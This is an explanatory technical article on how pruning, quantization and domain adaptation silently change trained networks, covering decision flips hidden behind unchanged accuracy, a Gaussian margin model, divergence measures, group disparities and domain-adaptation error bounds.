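# How pruning, quantization and domain adaptation change a trained neural network unnoticed, and how to test for it

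## Shrinking a trained network and moving it to a new domain

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts until the network performs some task well. Developers usually evaluate a network when training ends, and many then alter it before anyone uses it. They remove some of the weights (pruning), store the weights in fewer bits (quantization), or adjust the network to a kind of input that its training data did not cover (domain adaptation). The network that was evaluated is the original model, and any version made from it by one of these methods is a modified copy. The two often have nearly the same average score on a standard test, but their individual answers can differ. The affected items may include rare cases, examples involving members of minority groups, or harmful requests that the original model declined.

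### Weights, and why people change them

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as a stack of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. For a whole layer this is y = φ(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the biases and φ the non-linear function. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It runs the network on small batches of examples, measures the error, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce it, and moves the weight a little that way. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each possible answer, and the highest-scoring answer is the network's decision.

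The practical difficulty is the number of weights, which Tasou and colleagues put at around a trillion for the largest publicly known language models of late 2025. Even GPT-3, with 175 billion, needs 350 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, as Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *AWQ*, while a recent Nvidia data-centre processor, the B200, has 192. Size also slows a model down. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Lin and colleagues found that on a consumer graphics card its speed was limited by loading weights from memory, not by arithmetic. Storing each weight in fewer bits therefore gives faster answers. The *quantize* manual page of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, lists an 8-billion-weight model at 14.96 GiB and 29 tokens per second with 16 bits per weight, and at 4.58 GiB and 72 tokens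 per second with roughly 5.

Memory is even tighter on phones, in cars and on other embedded devices, but developers may want to run the network there because it works without a connection, responds without a round trip to a server, and keeps the user's data on the device. According to Google's June 2026 announcement *Gemma 4 QAT models*, a format designed for phones shrinks one Gemma 4 model to 1 GB. A hospital or a software company may instead use domain adaptation to get a network for its own scans or documents, because adjusting an existing network costs far less than training a new one.

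### Pruning

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. For example, pruning a neuron with the weights −0.80, 0.37, 0.12 and −0.04 to 50% sparsity keeps −0.80 and 0.37 and sets the other two to zero.

Magnitude pruning works on the assumption that a weight close to zero adds little to the sum, which is true only when the inputs are of similar size. If the neuron's four inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 5, the smallest weight contributes −0.20 and the weight of 0.12 contributes only 0.12, so magnitude pruning ranks these two in the wrong order. Some newer methods take the inputs into account. One is Wanda, which *ROSE* (2026) describes along with several related methods. It scores weights by combining their magnitude with the activations, the values that flow through the network when it processes data.

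Setting individual weights to zero does not automatically save time, because ordinary software multiplies by zero as it would by any other number. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of removing weights one at a time. Accuracy can hold up at high sparsity, but the speed-up needs special software and is unreliable. Structured pruning instead removes whole components, such as rows and columns of the weight tables, entire layers, or attention heads, which are the parts of a language model that relate each token to other tokens in the text. Many networks compute each layer's output as the input plus a correction, x + f(x), so if f is deleted, the input passes through unchanged. The resulting network is smaller and runs faster on ordinary hardware.

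### Quantization

The simplest form of quantization is round-to-nearest. The software divides the weights into groups, chooses a step size for each group, and stores each weight as the nearest available whole number of steps. In Lin and colleagues' version, the step is Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1), where max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group and N is the number of bits. With 4 bits, the divisor is 8 and the whole numbers run from −8 to 7. The largest absolute value among the four weights above is 0.80, so the step is 0.10.

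| Original weight | Weight ÷ 0.10 | Stored number | Quantized weight | Rounding error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.37 | 3.7 | 4 | 0.40 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

The rounding error is the quantized weight minus the original weight. Its size is at most half a step, unless the original weight falls outside the range of the scale. The step depends on the largest weight in the group, so one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others. Real groups are larger than four, typically 32 or 128 weights. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation that each additional bit halves the step and cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter.

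Each weight's error is multiplied by its input before it reaches the next layer. With the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 5, the original neuron's sum is −0.51 and the quantized neuron's is −0.30. Nearly all of the difference comes from the smallest weight, which was multiplied by the largest input.

Two widely used methods reduce this kind of damage. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights in sequence, adjusting those not yet rounded to keep the layer's output on a small sample of data close to the original. AWQ (Lin and colleagues) multiplies the weights that meet large activations by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. In the example, doubling the weight from −0.04 to −0.08 and halving the input to 2.5 leaves the exact product at −0.20. The doubled weight now rounds to −0.10 and contributes −0.25, an error of 0.05 compared with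 0.20 from plain rounding. Both methods depend on sample data, GPTQ more heavily. Lin and colleagues warn that GPTQ can fit the sample too closely and distort the network on other kinds of text.

GGUF is a file format, not a rounding method. Hugging Face's *GGUF*, a documentation page, describes a single file that holds a model's weights and the information needed to load them. The weights can be stored in many quantized types. Older types, such as Q4_0, give each block of 32 weights its own scale. The newer "K-quants" use blocks of 256, divided into smaller groups with their own scales. A build is one quantized file, made from one model with one method and one setting. Kurt made 13 builds of a single 8-billion-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so saying that someone "uses Llama 3.1 8B" doesn't specify which weights they are running.

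All of these are forms of post-training quantization, which rounds a finished network using at most a few thousand data samples and a few hours of computing. Quantization-aware training builds the rounding into training. As Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, the training software keeps a full-precision copy of the weights but computes every answer with a rounded version, so training corrects for rounding errors. One obstacle is that a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the weight. The common remedy, the straight-through estimator, computes a direction as if rounding changed nothing.

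Quantization-aware training takes more compute than plain rounding and generally preserves quality better at very few bits. Apple used it to compress its 2025 phone model to 2 bits per weight (*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, 2025), and in June 2026 described compressing its current generation the same way. The extra training also makes the modified copy harder to reason about, because it can move a weight by more than the half step that limits plain rounding.

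### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation adjusts a network trained on one kind of data, the source domain, to work on another, the target domain. Its two common forms differ in the data available.

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has examples labelled with the right answers from the source domain, but only unlabelled examples from the target domain. A typical case is a network that learned to recognise pedestrians from labelled daytime photographs and must now work on unlabelled night ones. Some methods train the network until its internal activations for night images have the same statistical distribution as those for day images, in the hope that the old decision rule will still work. Others treat the network's confident guesses on night images as correct labels and train on them.

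Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on a smaller, usually specialised dataset, most often with the desired answers included. It can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights W and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x, where B and A are long, thin tables of numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, meaning that the short side of each table is 32 numbers, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Although W is frozen, the network's behaviour can still change on any input, because the attached adapter contributes to the sum for every input, including those unrelated to the special task.

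A single network can also undergo several of these modifications. Apple trained LoRA adapters to recover quality lost to compression, and it offers outside developers a toolkit for training rank-32 adapters that add new skills to the phone model. Each adapter works with only one version of the underlying model. An app on a phone may therefore run a network that Apple has quantized and repaired and a third party has then specialised.

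### What the usual checks measure

The standard check on a modified copy is to compare its accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, with the original model's on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers. Suppose the original gets 750 of 1,000 items right. In the modified copy, 30 of those right answers become wrong, and 30 wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 75.0%, although 60 items, or 6% of the benchmark, have switched between right and wrong.

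Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call such changes flips. If b out of n items go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the flip rate is (b + c)/n and the net shift in accuracy is (c − b)/n. Two accuracy scores give the net shift but only loosely limit the flip rate. A proof by Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, implies that two models with 75% accuracy each may agree on every item or differ in correctness on up to half of them. Dutta and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong. In a wider sense, a change from one wrong answer to another is also a flip, and including those changes raised their counts on multiple-choice tests by another 20 to 40%.

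Published before-and-after figures usually show only the net change. Apple's 2025 report gives two benchmark scores for each model at 16 bits and after compression. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the phone model fell from 67.8 to 64.4 and the server model from 80.0 to 79.2. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the server model rose from 89.1 to 90.2. That 1.1-point rise could come from a few flips or from many.

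A second common measure for language models is perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next in a test text. Lower is better. Large damage shows up clearly. Lin and colleagues found that plain rounding to 3 bits raised the perplexity of OPT-6.7B, an open language model, from 10.86 to 23.54, while AWQ raised it only to 11.39. But gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others here too. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4 in the original model and 0.2 and 0.8 in the copy, the perplexity is 2.5 in both cases.

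Three of the 5-bit builds Kurt measured had the same perplexity, 7.43, but different scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems: 79.08, 78.47 and 75.66. The original model had a perplexity of 7.32 and scored 77.63. Some of the spread may be noise because the test set is finite, and Kurt gives the same caution about small gains. llama.cpp's manual also names Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities token by token, so changes do not cancel out as they can in perplexity.

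A change in a modified network is silent when the checks run before release don't detect it, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. Whether a change is silent therefore depends on the checks. A developer who compares only accuracies can miss 60 flips in 1,000 answers that comparing the answers one by one would reveal.

A flip is not necessarily harmful, and half of the 60 flips in the example are corrections. Dutta and colleagues, who argue for counting flips, accept that accuracy alone may be enough when the task in use closely matches the benchmark. Much depends on where the losses fall. If the 30 lost answers are spread evenly over the test, they may not affect any one group much. But suppose they all belong to one group of 50 items, of which the original model got 45 right, and the 30 gains lie elsewhere. Accuracy for that group then drops from 90% to 30%, while accuracy for the whole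 test stays at 75.0%.

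## Theory of compression: why small weight changes reverse decisions

Compression changes nearly every score a network computes, mostly by small amounts. A small change reverses a decision only when the margin, the chosen answer's lead over the runner-up, was already small. In the quantization example above, a neuron's sum rose from −0.51 to −0.30. Suppose this sum is the runner-up's score. If the best answer scores −0.40 before and after quantization, its margin of 0.11 disappears and the decision flips. If the best answer scores −0.10 instead, its margin shrinks from 0.41 to 0.20 and the decision stands.

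### The margin model

Let m be a decision's margin in the original model and m + ε its margin in the modified copy. In a quantized copy, ε combines the effects of many rounding errors. Sums of many small, roughly independent errors tend towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) therefore treats Gaussian noise as a standard approximation when many components contribute to the margin.

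Suppose that ε has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that its size does not depend on m. The decision flips when ε is negative and larger in size than m, which happens with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below x. For σ = 0.5 the formula gives:

| Margin m | m in units of σ | Probability of a flip |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
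| 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.1% |

An exact tie is a coin toss, and tripling the margin from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts the risk more than a hundredfold.

A given build contains the same rounding errors every time it runs, so the probability describes the share of decisions that flip, not chance variation between runs. Of 1,000 decisions with a margin of 0.5, about 160 flip. The particular errors determine which ones, so two builds with the same number of bits can, for instance, refuse different harmful requests.

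Averaging the formula over all items gives the expected flip rate. When σ is small, this rate is close to 0.4 × ρ × σ, where ρ is the density of margins near zero, so doubling either the noise or the number of near-ties doubles the flips. If 10% of the items have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, then ρ is 0.1, and noise of σ = 0.25 flips about 1% of all items.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) reports both effects in a 421-million-weight network that chooses among named options. Removing one bit should roughly double the noise, and with it the flip rate. On synthetic test items, the flip rate was 1.5% at 6 bits, 2.9% at 5 and 5.4% at 4. It jumped to 15.3% at 3 bits because the noise was no longer small and the margins had also drifted downwards.

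Rounding to 4 bits flipped more decisions on unfamiliar questions, where near-ties were more common. On items resembling the training data, the median margin was 5.7 and rounding flipped 4.3% of decisions. On public benchmark questions, which were unlike anything in training, the median margin was 0.7 and the same rounding flipped 21.4%. A modified copy that looks stable on familiar test items can therefore be much less stable on others.

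For linear classifiers, which compute a single weighted sum, *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) proved an upper bound on how often the rounded classifier disagrees with the original. The bound grows with the square of the rounding step and shrinks with the square of the margin. It needs no Gaussian assumption, but it is loose. At a margin of three noise units (3σ), a bound of this kind allows a flip rate of up to 5.6%, compared with 0.1% in the Gaussian model.

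### A test on reward models

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested the formula on reward models in *The Vulnerability Window*. Reward models take a question and an answer and return a single score. Developers use these scores to train language models and to pick the best of several answers. The study tested 30 combinations of eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and four 4-bit quantization methods.

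Each version scored 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that specifies the better answer in each pair. The margin is the difference between the two scores, and a flip is a reversed ranking. Because a pair has only two rankings, every flip makes a right ranking wrong or a wrong one right. Shewale and colleagues measured σ as the standard deviation of the change in margin instead of fitting it to the flips. In their main check, they estimated σ on half of the pairs and used it to predict the flip rate on the other half.

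Quantization flipped between 1.1% and 12.3% of the decisions. Gains and losses cancelled out most clearly in a model based on Llama-3.2-1B and stored in NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels. Its accuracy only fell from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 60 decisions changed from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, together 4.0% of the total. General-purpose language models also show flips while their accuracy stays level.

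In each of the 30 combinations, 89% to 100% of the flips had margins below two noise units. This result is more informative when fewer of the comparisons have margins that small. For the 8-billion-weight model in NF4, 7% of the comparisons did, and they included all of the flips. For the 0.6-billion-weight model in FP4, another 4-bit format, 64% of the comparisons did, so finding nearly all the flips among them is much less informative.

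The formula overestimated the flip rate in all 30 combinations. On the held-out pairs, it predicted 7.3% for the Llama-3.2-1B model in NF4, but the actual rate was 3.8%. For the smallest model with plain rounding, it predicted 15.7% and the actual rate was 12.5%. Shewale and colleagues do not explain the gap. It may arise partly because the noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so a few very large errors raise σ more than they raise the number of flips.

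Larger models had fewer flips. The four models based on Qwen3 share one training recipe and differ mainly in size:

| Weights (billions) | Flip rate, NF4 | Net shift in accuracy, NF4 (points) | Flip rate, plain rounding | Net shift in accuracy, plain rounding (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 6.8% | −2.1 | 12.3% | −5.0 |
| 1.7 | 3.6% | −1.0 | 6.2% | −3.3 |
| 4 | 1.2% | −0.4 | 2.3% | −0.6 |
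| 8 | 1.2% | −0.2 | 1.6% | −0.7 |

The margin model explains this trend by the ratio of the noise to the spread of each model's margins. With NF4 quantization, that ratio fell from 0.34 in the smallest model to 0.10 in the largest, and the share of comparisons within two noise units fell from 25% to 7%.

A more careful rounding method does not always reduce σ, though, because accurate layer outputs do not guarantee a small error in the margin. In Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ reproduced the outputs of the layers tested about three times as accurately as plain rounding, yet it flipped more decisions (9.2% against 7.0%).

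In the same study, the original Llama-3.2-1B reward model and its NF4 copy scored the same 64 candidate answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, and each picked the answer it scored highest. They picked different answers on 50.3% of the problems. Some of these differences arose only because 16-bit scores are coarse enough to produce exact ties for the highest score. Excluding ties, the figure was 34.5%.

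The margin model predicts such a high figure, because the best two of 64 candidates often have nearly equal scores. Most of the swapped candidates reached the same result in different words, and the final answer differed on only 4.5% of problems. The original's choices were correct 0.8 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 1.7), so the experiment does not settle whether the copy was worse at choosing.

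The formula errs on the safe side for reward models, but it can predict too few flips for generative judges, which are language models that read both answers and name the better one. For these judges, the margin is the difference between the scores of the tokens "A" and "B". For the judge Qwen2.5-3B with plain 4-bit rounding, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did. Some decisions flipped despite margins of three to five noise units, which Gaussian noise would almost never reverse. The prediction was also slightly too low in one of the other five combinations.

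Evidence from other kinds of network supports the general shape of the curve. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined two diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a passage out of order. With weights and activations in 4 bits, tokens with a margin below 0.1 flipped 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% that the theory predicts. The fitted Gaussian curve differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points in the two models. This was an easier test than the one on reward models, because Xu and colleagues chose σ to fit the flips. In *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, Xiao and Cao (2026) also found that margins relative to noise predict flips in vector search, where software ranks stored items by their similarity to a query.

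The margin alone is enough to find the decisions at risk. When one flipped and one unflipped RewardBench comparison were compared, the flipped one had the smaller original margin 92.7% of the time, and dividing every margin by the same σ cannot change that order. Shewale and colleagues estimated the flip rate more accurately by counting flips on 200 sample pairs than by using the formula. The count predicted the rate on the remaining pairs with an average error of 1.0 point, against 2.4 for the formula.

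The formula was more useful when the new items came from a different dataset. With σ estimated on RewardBench, it predicted the flip rate on a set of mathematics problems to within 0.6 points, whereas assuming the RewardBench flip rate would stay the same gave an error of 3.4 points. A logistic curve fitted to the margins had an error of 0.3 points, so the advantage came from using the margins, not from the Gaussian form.

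### From divergence to flips

Reports on compressed language models often give no flip rate. They give a divergence, which measures how far the copy's probabilities have moved from the original's. At one position in a text, let p(v) be the original's probability for token v as the next token, and q(v) the copy's. Two common measures are

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the sum over all tokens of p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v));
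- total variation: half the sum over all tokens of |p(v) − q(v)|, which is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others.

Both are zero when the two models agree exactly, and an evaluator averages them over many positions. They grow at different speeds, as an example with two tokens shows:

| Original | Copy | Total variation | KL divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
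| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.525, 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.011 | same |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.150 | 0.045 | flips |

Doubling the shift doubles total variation but quadruples KL divergence.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, uses this difference to explain how each measure relates to flips. Suppose compression moves the network's raw scores by amounts of typical size s. The margins then also move in proportion to s, so the flip rate is proportional to s when s is small. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed. Near its minimum, a smooth function grows with the square of the distance from it, so KL divergence grows as s². The flip rate therefore grows as the square root of KL divergence.

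In practice, lowering KL divergence lowers the flip rate by a smaller proportion. Felicio compared Gemma 3 models compressed by quantization-aware training with the same models rounded after training. With quantization-aware training, KL divergence was 29% to 57% of its value in the rounded models, while the flip rate was 55% to 77% of its value. The flip-rate ratios are close to the square roots of 0.29 and 0.57, which are 0.54 and 0.75.

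Total variation and flips both grow in proportion to s, but that alone does not make them nearly equal. The reason they are nearly equal is easiest to see when only two tokens compete. If the leading token has margin g, its probability is P = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and a small change Δg in the margin shifts P(1 − P) × |Δg| of probability between the two tokens. Suppose margins occur with a constant density ρ. The integral of P(1 − P) over all margins from zero upwards is ½, because P rises from ½ at a tie to 1 at a very large margin. Average total variation is therefore ρ × ½ × the average |Δg|.

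The flip rate is the same. A change of size |Δg| can reverse only decisions with margins smaller than |Δg|, which make up a share ρ × |Δg| of all decisions, and half of the changes push toward a reversal.

In real text, more margins are close to zero than in this case, which adds flips, and tokens outside the top two also gain or lose probability, which adds total variation. These effects largely offset each other.

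Felicio measured the relation between flip rate and total variation on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open language models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The copies covered nine kinds of change, including rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, several forms of pruning, the removal of whole layers and random noise. Each copy and its original received the same text, and a flip meant that their most probable next tokens differed. The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.03 thus corresponds to a change in roughly 3% of next-token choices.

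The conversion from KL divergence to flips varied fourfold between models and texts, because evaluators average KL divergence over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose every token in one text has a divergence of 0.04, while in another text a quarter of the tokens have 0.16 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.04, but the square roots of the token divergences average 0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so the second text should have about half as many flips. Felicio found that divergence was concentrated in this way in solutions to mathematical word problems, where most tokens are nearly certain.

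Within a single model and text, KL divergence almost always ranked the copies correctly by flip rate. When two copies came from different models and texts and their flip rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of cases and the lower total variation in 1.3%.

Both relations are approximate. The square-root relation increasingly underestimates flips once KL divergence exceeds about 0.25. It becomes unusable at 2 bits per weight, where 94% to 100% of next-token choices changed, because the flip rate can hardly rise any further. On computer code, total variation overestimated the flips of one new model by about 10%.

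Felicio could prove only a much weaker result than the observed ratio. A top token can change only if total variation at that position is at least half the probability gap between the top two tokens. The resulting upper limit on the flip rate was typically about six times the rate measured in the copies.

The largest departure came from outside Felicio's set of models. On the familiar test items, Khan and Tiwari found a median ratio of 0.92 for rounding but only 0.07 for deleting layers. The ratio for deletion was low because removing the top seven layers cut the network's average confidence in its chosen option from 92% to 35% but usually left the same option first. On the unfamiliar questions, where near-ties were common, the ratio for rounding rose to 1.83. Total variation is therefore a good substitute for a flip count when compression disturbs the scores like random noise, but not when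 it rescales them.

### Why pruning can hurt some groups more

Groups of people or objects can differ in how close the model's decisions about them are to a tie, so the same compression can affect the groups unequally. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a theory of this for pruning. The theory concerns the loss, a number that training is designed to minimise and that rises as answers become more wrong or less confident.

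Let θ be the original weights, d the change that pruning makes to them, and L_a the average loss on group a. For small d, a standard expansion gives

L_a(θ + d) − L_a(θ) ≈ g_a·d + ½ d·H_a d.

Here g_a is the gradient, the slope of the group's loss at the original weights, and H_a is the Hessian, a table that describes how the slope itself changes. The right-hand side is at most

‖g_a‖ × ‖d‖ + ½ λ_a × ‖d‖²,

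where the double bars denote length and λ_a is the largest curvature in any direction. All groups share the same pruned network, so d is the same for all of them. Any difference in damage must come from the gradient and the curvature.

The gradient term tends to disadvantage small groups. Training stops where the gradient of the total loss is zero. The total loss weights each group by its size, so with two groups, the weighted gradients must cancel. If one group has 900 examples and the other 100, the smaller group's gradient is nine times as large.

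The proof by Tran and colleagues applies only to two groups at an exact minimum of the loss. With three groups, the gradients of the two larger groups can cancel while the smallest group's gradient is zero, so group size alone no longer determines which groups have larger gradients. Gradients also tend to be larger for groups on which the network makes larger errors.

The curvature term also depends on the margin. Tran and colleagues show that, for a classifier with two possible answers, each item's contribution to the upper bound on curvature contains the factor f(1 − f), where f is the probability the classifier gives to one of the answers. This factor is 0.25 at f = 0.5, where the two answers tie, and about 0.01 at f = 0.99. A group with many items near the decision boundary, where the network is undecided, can therefore have a high curvature and lose more when pruning removes weights.

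Tran and colleagues tested these ideas on UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 photographs of faces. They trained a ResNet-18 network to classify ethnicity and applied magnitude pruning at increasing sparsity. The largest group, labelled White, made up 42% of the images. Its accuracy hardly changed and even rose at high sparsity. The smallest group, labelled Others, made up 7%. It had lower accuracy and a larger gradient norm before pruning, and its accuracy fell sharply as sparsity increased.

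This agrees with the theory but doesn't isolate its mechanism. In nearly all of the experiments, the groups are also the labels the network has to predict, so a pruned network that favoured common labels would produce the same pattern. In one experiment where the labels were ethnicities and the groups were age bands, the gap between the best and worst group narrowed with heavier pruning, from 17.9 points at 30% sparsity to 13.4 at 90%.

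The inequality only limits how much a group can lose, so a group with a higher limit may still lose less than one with a lower limit. The first term, g_a·d, can be negative, and pruning may then help the group. At 90% sparsity, d is no longer small, and the neglected terms may dominate.

As a remedy, Tran and colleagues retrained networks under a constraint that pushes the groups' losses towards equality. In the experiment with age bands, retraining after 90% pruning reduced the gap from 13.4 points to 5, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

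### Harm and direction

We can use margins and noise to predict how many decisions will change and roughly which ones, but we have to assess separately whether the changes are harmful and in which direction they lean.

When a decision with a small margin flips, it likely flips to the runner-up. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of language models that call software tools, concludes that quantization mostly amplifies mistakes the original model already made. Only 0.18% of the failures after quantization were new.

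Even noise that favours neither side usually lowers accuracy somewhat, because the original model is right more often than wrong, so more right answers than wrong ones can flip. In the smallest of the Qwen3-based reward models, with plain rounding, 82% of the comparisons within two noise units were originally right. Rounding flipped 16.1% of these and 30.7% of those that were originally wrong, so 332 decisions became wrong and 137 became right.

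On some kinds of item, base rates do not determine whether harmful or helpful flips are more common. Shewale and colleagues also had the reward models choose between one correct solution to a mathematics problem and three wrong ones written to be persuasive. NF4 made one family of models easier to fool, with 73 harmful flips and 35 helpful ones, but made the other harder to fool, with 13 harmful and 41 helpful.

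Compression can also change margins systematically, which the assumption of zero-mean noise leaves out. Xu and colleagues found that one quantization method shrank the margin between the top two tokens by 26% in one of their models. Shrinkage alone doesn't reverse decisions, because a positive margin multiplied by 0.74 is still positive, but it makes them easier for noise to reverse. Khan and Tiwari instead found that all margins shifted down by roughly the same amount, which can reverse decisions even without noise. When Shewale and colleagues added both effects to the formula, its predictions improved in only 17 of their 30 combinations.

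Two copies with similar flip rates can differ greatly in accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on mathematical word problems. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8 points.

One reason is that a trivial choice can determine the rest of an answer. Xu and colleagues traced a problem in which both versions of a diffusion model wrote the same correct expression, 23786 − 8417 − 9092. The original then left a blank line and did the two subtractions one at a time. In the quantized copy, the choice of which position to fill next was nearly tied, and the model wrote an equals sign, which committed it to finishing the calculation on one line. It added 8417 and 9092 without writing out the steps, got 16419 instead of 17509, and answered 7277 instead of 6277.

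## Theory of domain adaptation: why the available checks can miss failure

A developer who compresses a network can run the original model and the modified copy on the same labelled test. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has labels only for the source domain, so they can't run such a test on the target domain. They must infer the adapted network's target error from its source error and from how similar the two sets of inputs look. The network can get every target item wrong even when its source error is zero and the two sets of inputs look indistinguishable.

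### The standard bound

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target items that a classifier h gets wrong, and let h belong to a fixed family of classifiers, such as all networks with one architecture. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, the bound is

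ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

- The domain distance, ½d, compares how often two classifiers disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. It is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair in the family.
- The joint error, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in the family achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. When h is wrong on a target item, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens on at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the items. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 4%, ½d is 5% and the joint error λ is 2%, the target error is at most 11%.

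The developer can measure the source error with labelled source data, and can estimate the distance from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse the classifier does, the closer the domains are. But measuring λ requires target labels, because λ includes an error on the target. Ben-David and colleagues expected λ to be small in the cases that matter. For example, a developer can adapt a spam filter to a new user because people mostly agree on what spam is.

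*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the bound with a training objective that eliminates the source-error term, leaving only the distance, λ and a small tolerance. Stavropoulos notes that λ is unavoidable in the worst case and that developers generally cannot estimate it without target labels.

### A perfect alignment with 100% target error

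The adaptation methods that align internal activations across domains treat the network as a transformation, which turns each input into a representation, followed by a classifier. Aligning the representations while keeping the source error low reduces the two terms of the bound that the developer can measure. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example with a single number as input in which this procedure fails completely:

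| | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs x | spread evenly from −1 to 0 | spread evenly from 1 to 2 |
| Right label | 0 up to −0.5, then 1 | 1 up to 1.5, then 0 |
| Transformation | z = x + 1 | z = x − 1 |
| Transformed inputs z | spread evenly from 0 to 1 | spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
| Right label in terms of z | 0 up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 up to 0.5, then 0 |

Before the transformation, a classifier that answers 1 if x lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 otherwise, is perfect on both domains. The transformation maps both the source input −0.8 and the target input 1.2 to z = 0.2, although the correct label is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Any answer at 0.2 is therefore wrong in exactly one domain. The same holds for every other z, so ε_S + ε_T = 1 for every classifier that takes z as input. Training brings the source error down to zero, and the target error is then 100%.

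Everything the developer can measure looks ideal. The source error is zero. The transformed inputs have identical distributions, so every measure of distance between them is zero and no classifier can distinguish the domains better than chance. The network outputs 1 for half of the target items, which is the correct share, and every prediction may have full confidence.

The bound still holds. For classifiers that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it, the transformation reduces the domain distance from 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1. The bound allows a target error of 100% both before and after the alignment, but the large term is now λ, which the developer cannot measure, unlike the domain distance.

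More unlabelled data would not help. If the transformation for target inputs were z = 2 − x instead, the domains would still align exactly, but the labels would also match and the target error would be zero. All the measurements above would be the same in both cases.

### Different class frequencies

In this example the alignment happened to match the wrong halves. When the classes have different frequencies in the two domains, some error is inevitable under any exact alignment. Zhao and colleagues proved that, for two classes,

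ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)², provided that d_Y ≥ d_Z.

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains' label frequencies, and d_Z is the same distance between their representations. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound matters when a class is much more common in one domain than in the other and training has made the representations nearly identical. This could happen if a hospital adapted a network from a specialist clinic, where many patients have the disease, to general screening, where few do.

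If the representations have the same distribution in both domains, the network predicts each label at the same rate in both, so its predictions cannot match the label frequencies of both domains when those frequencies differ.

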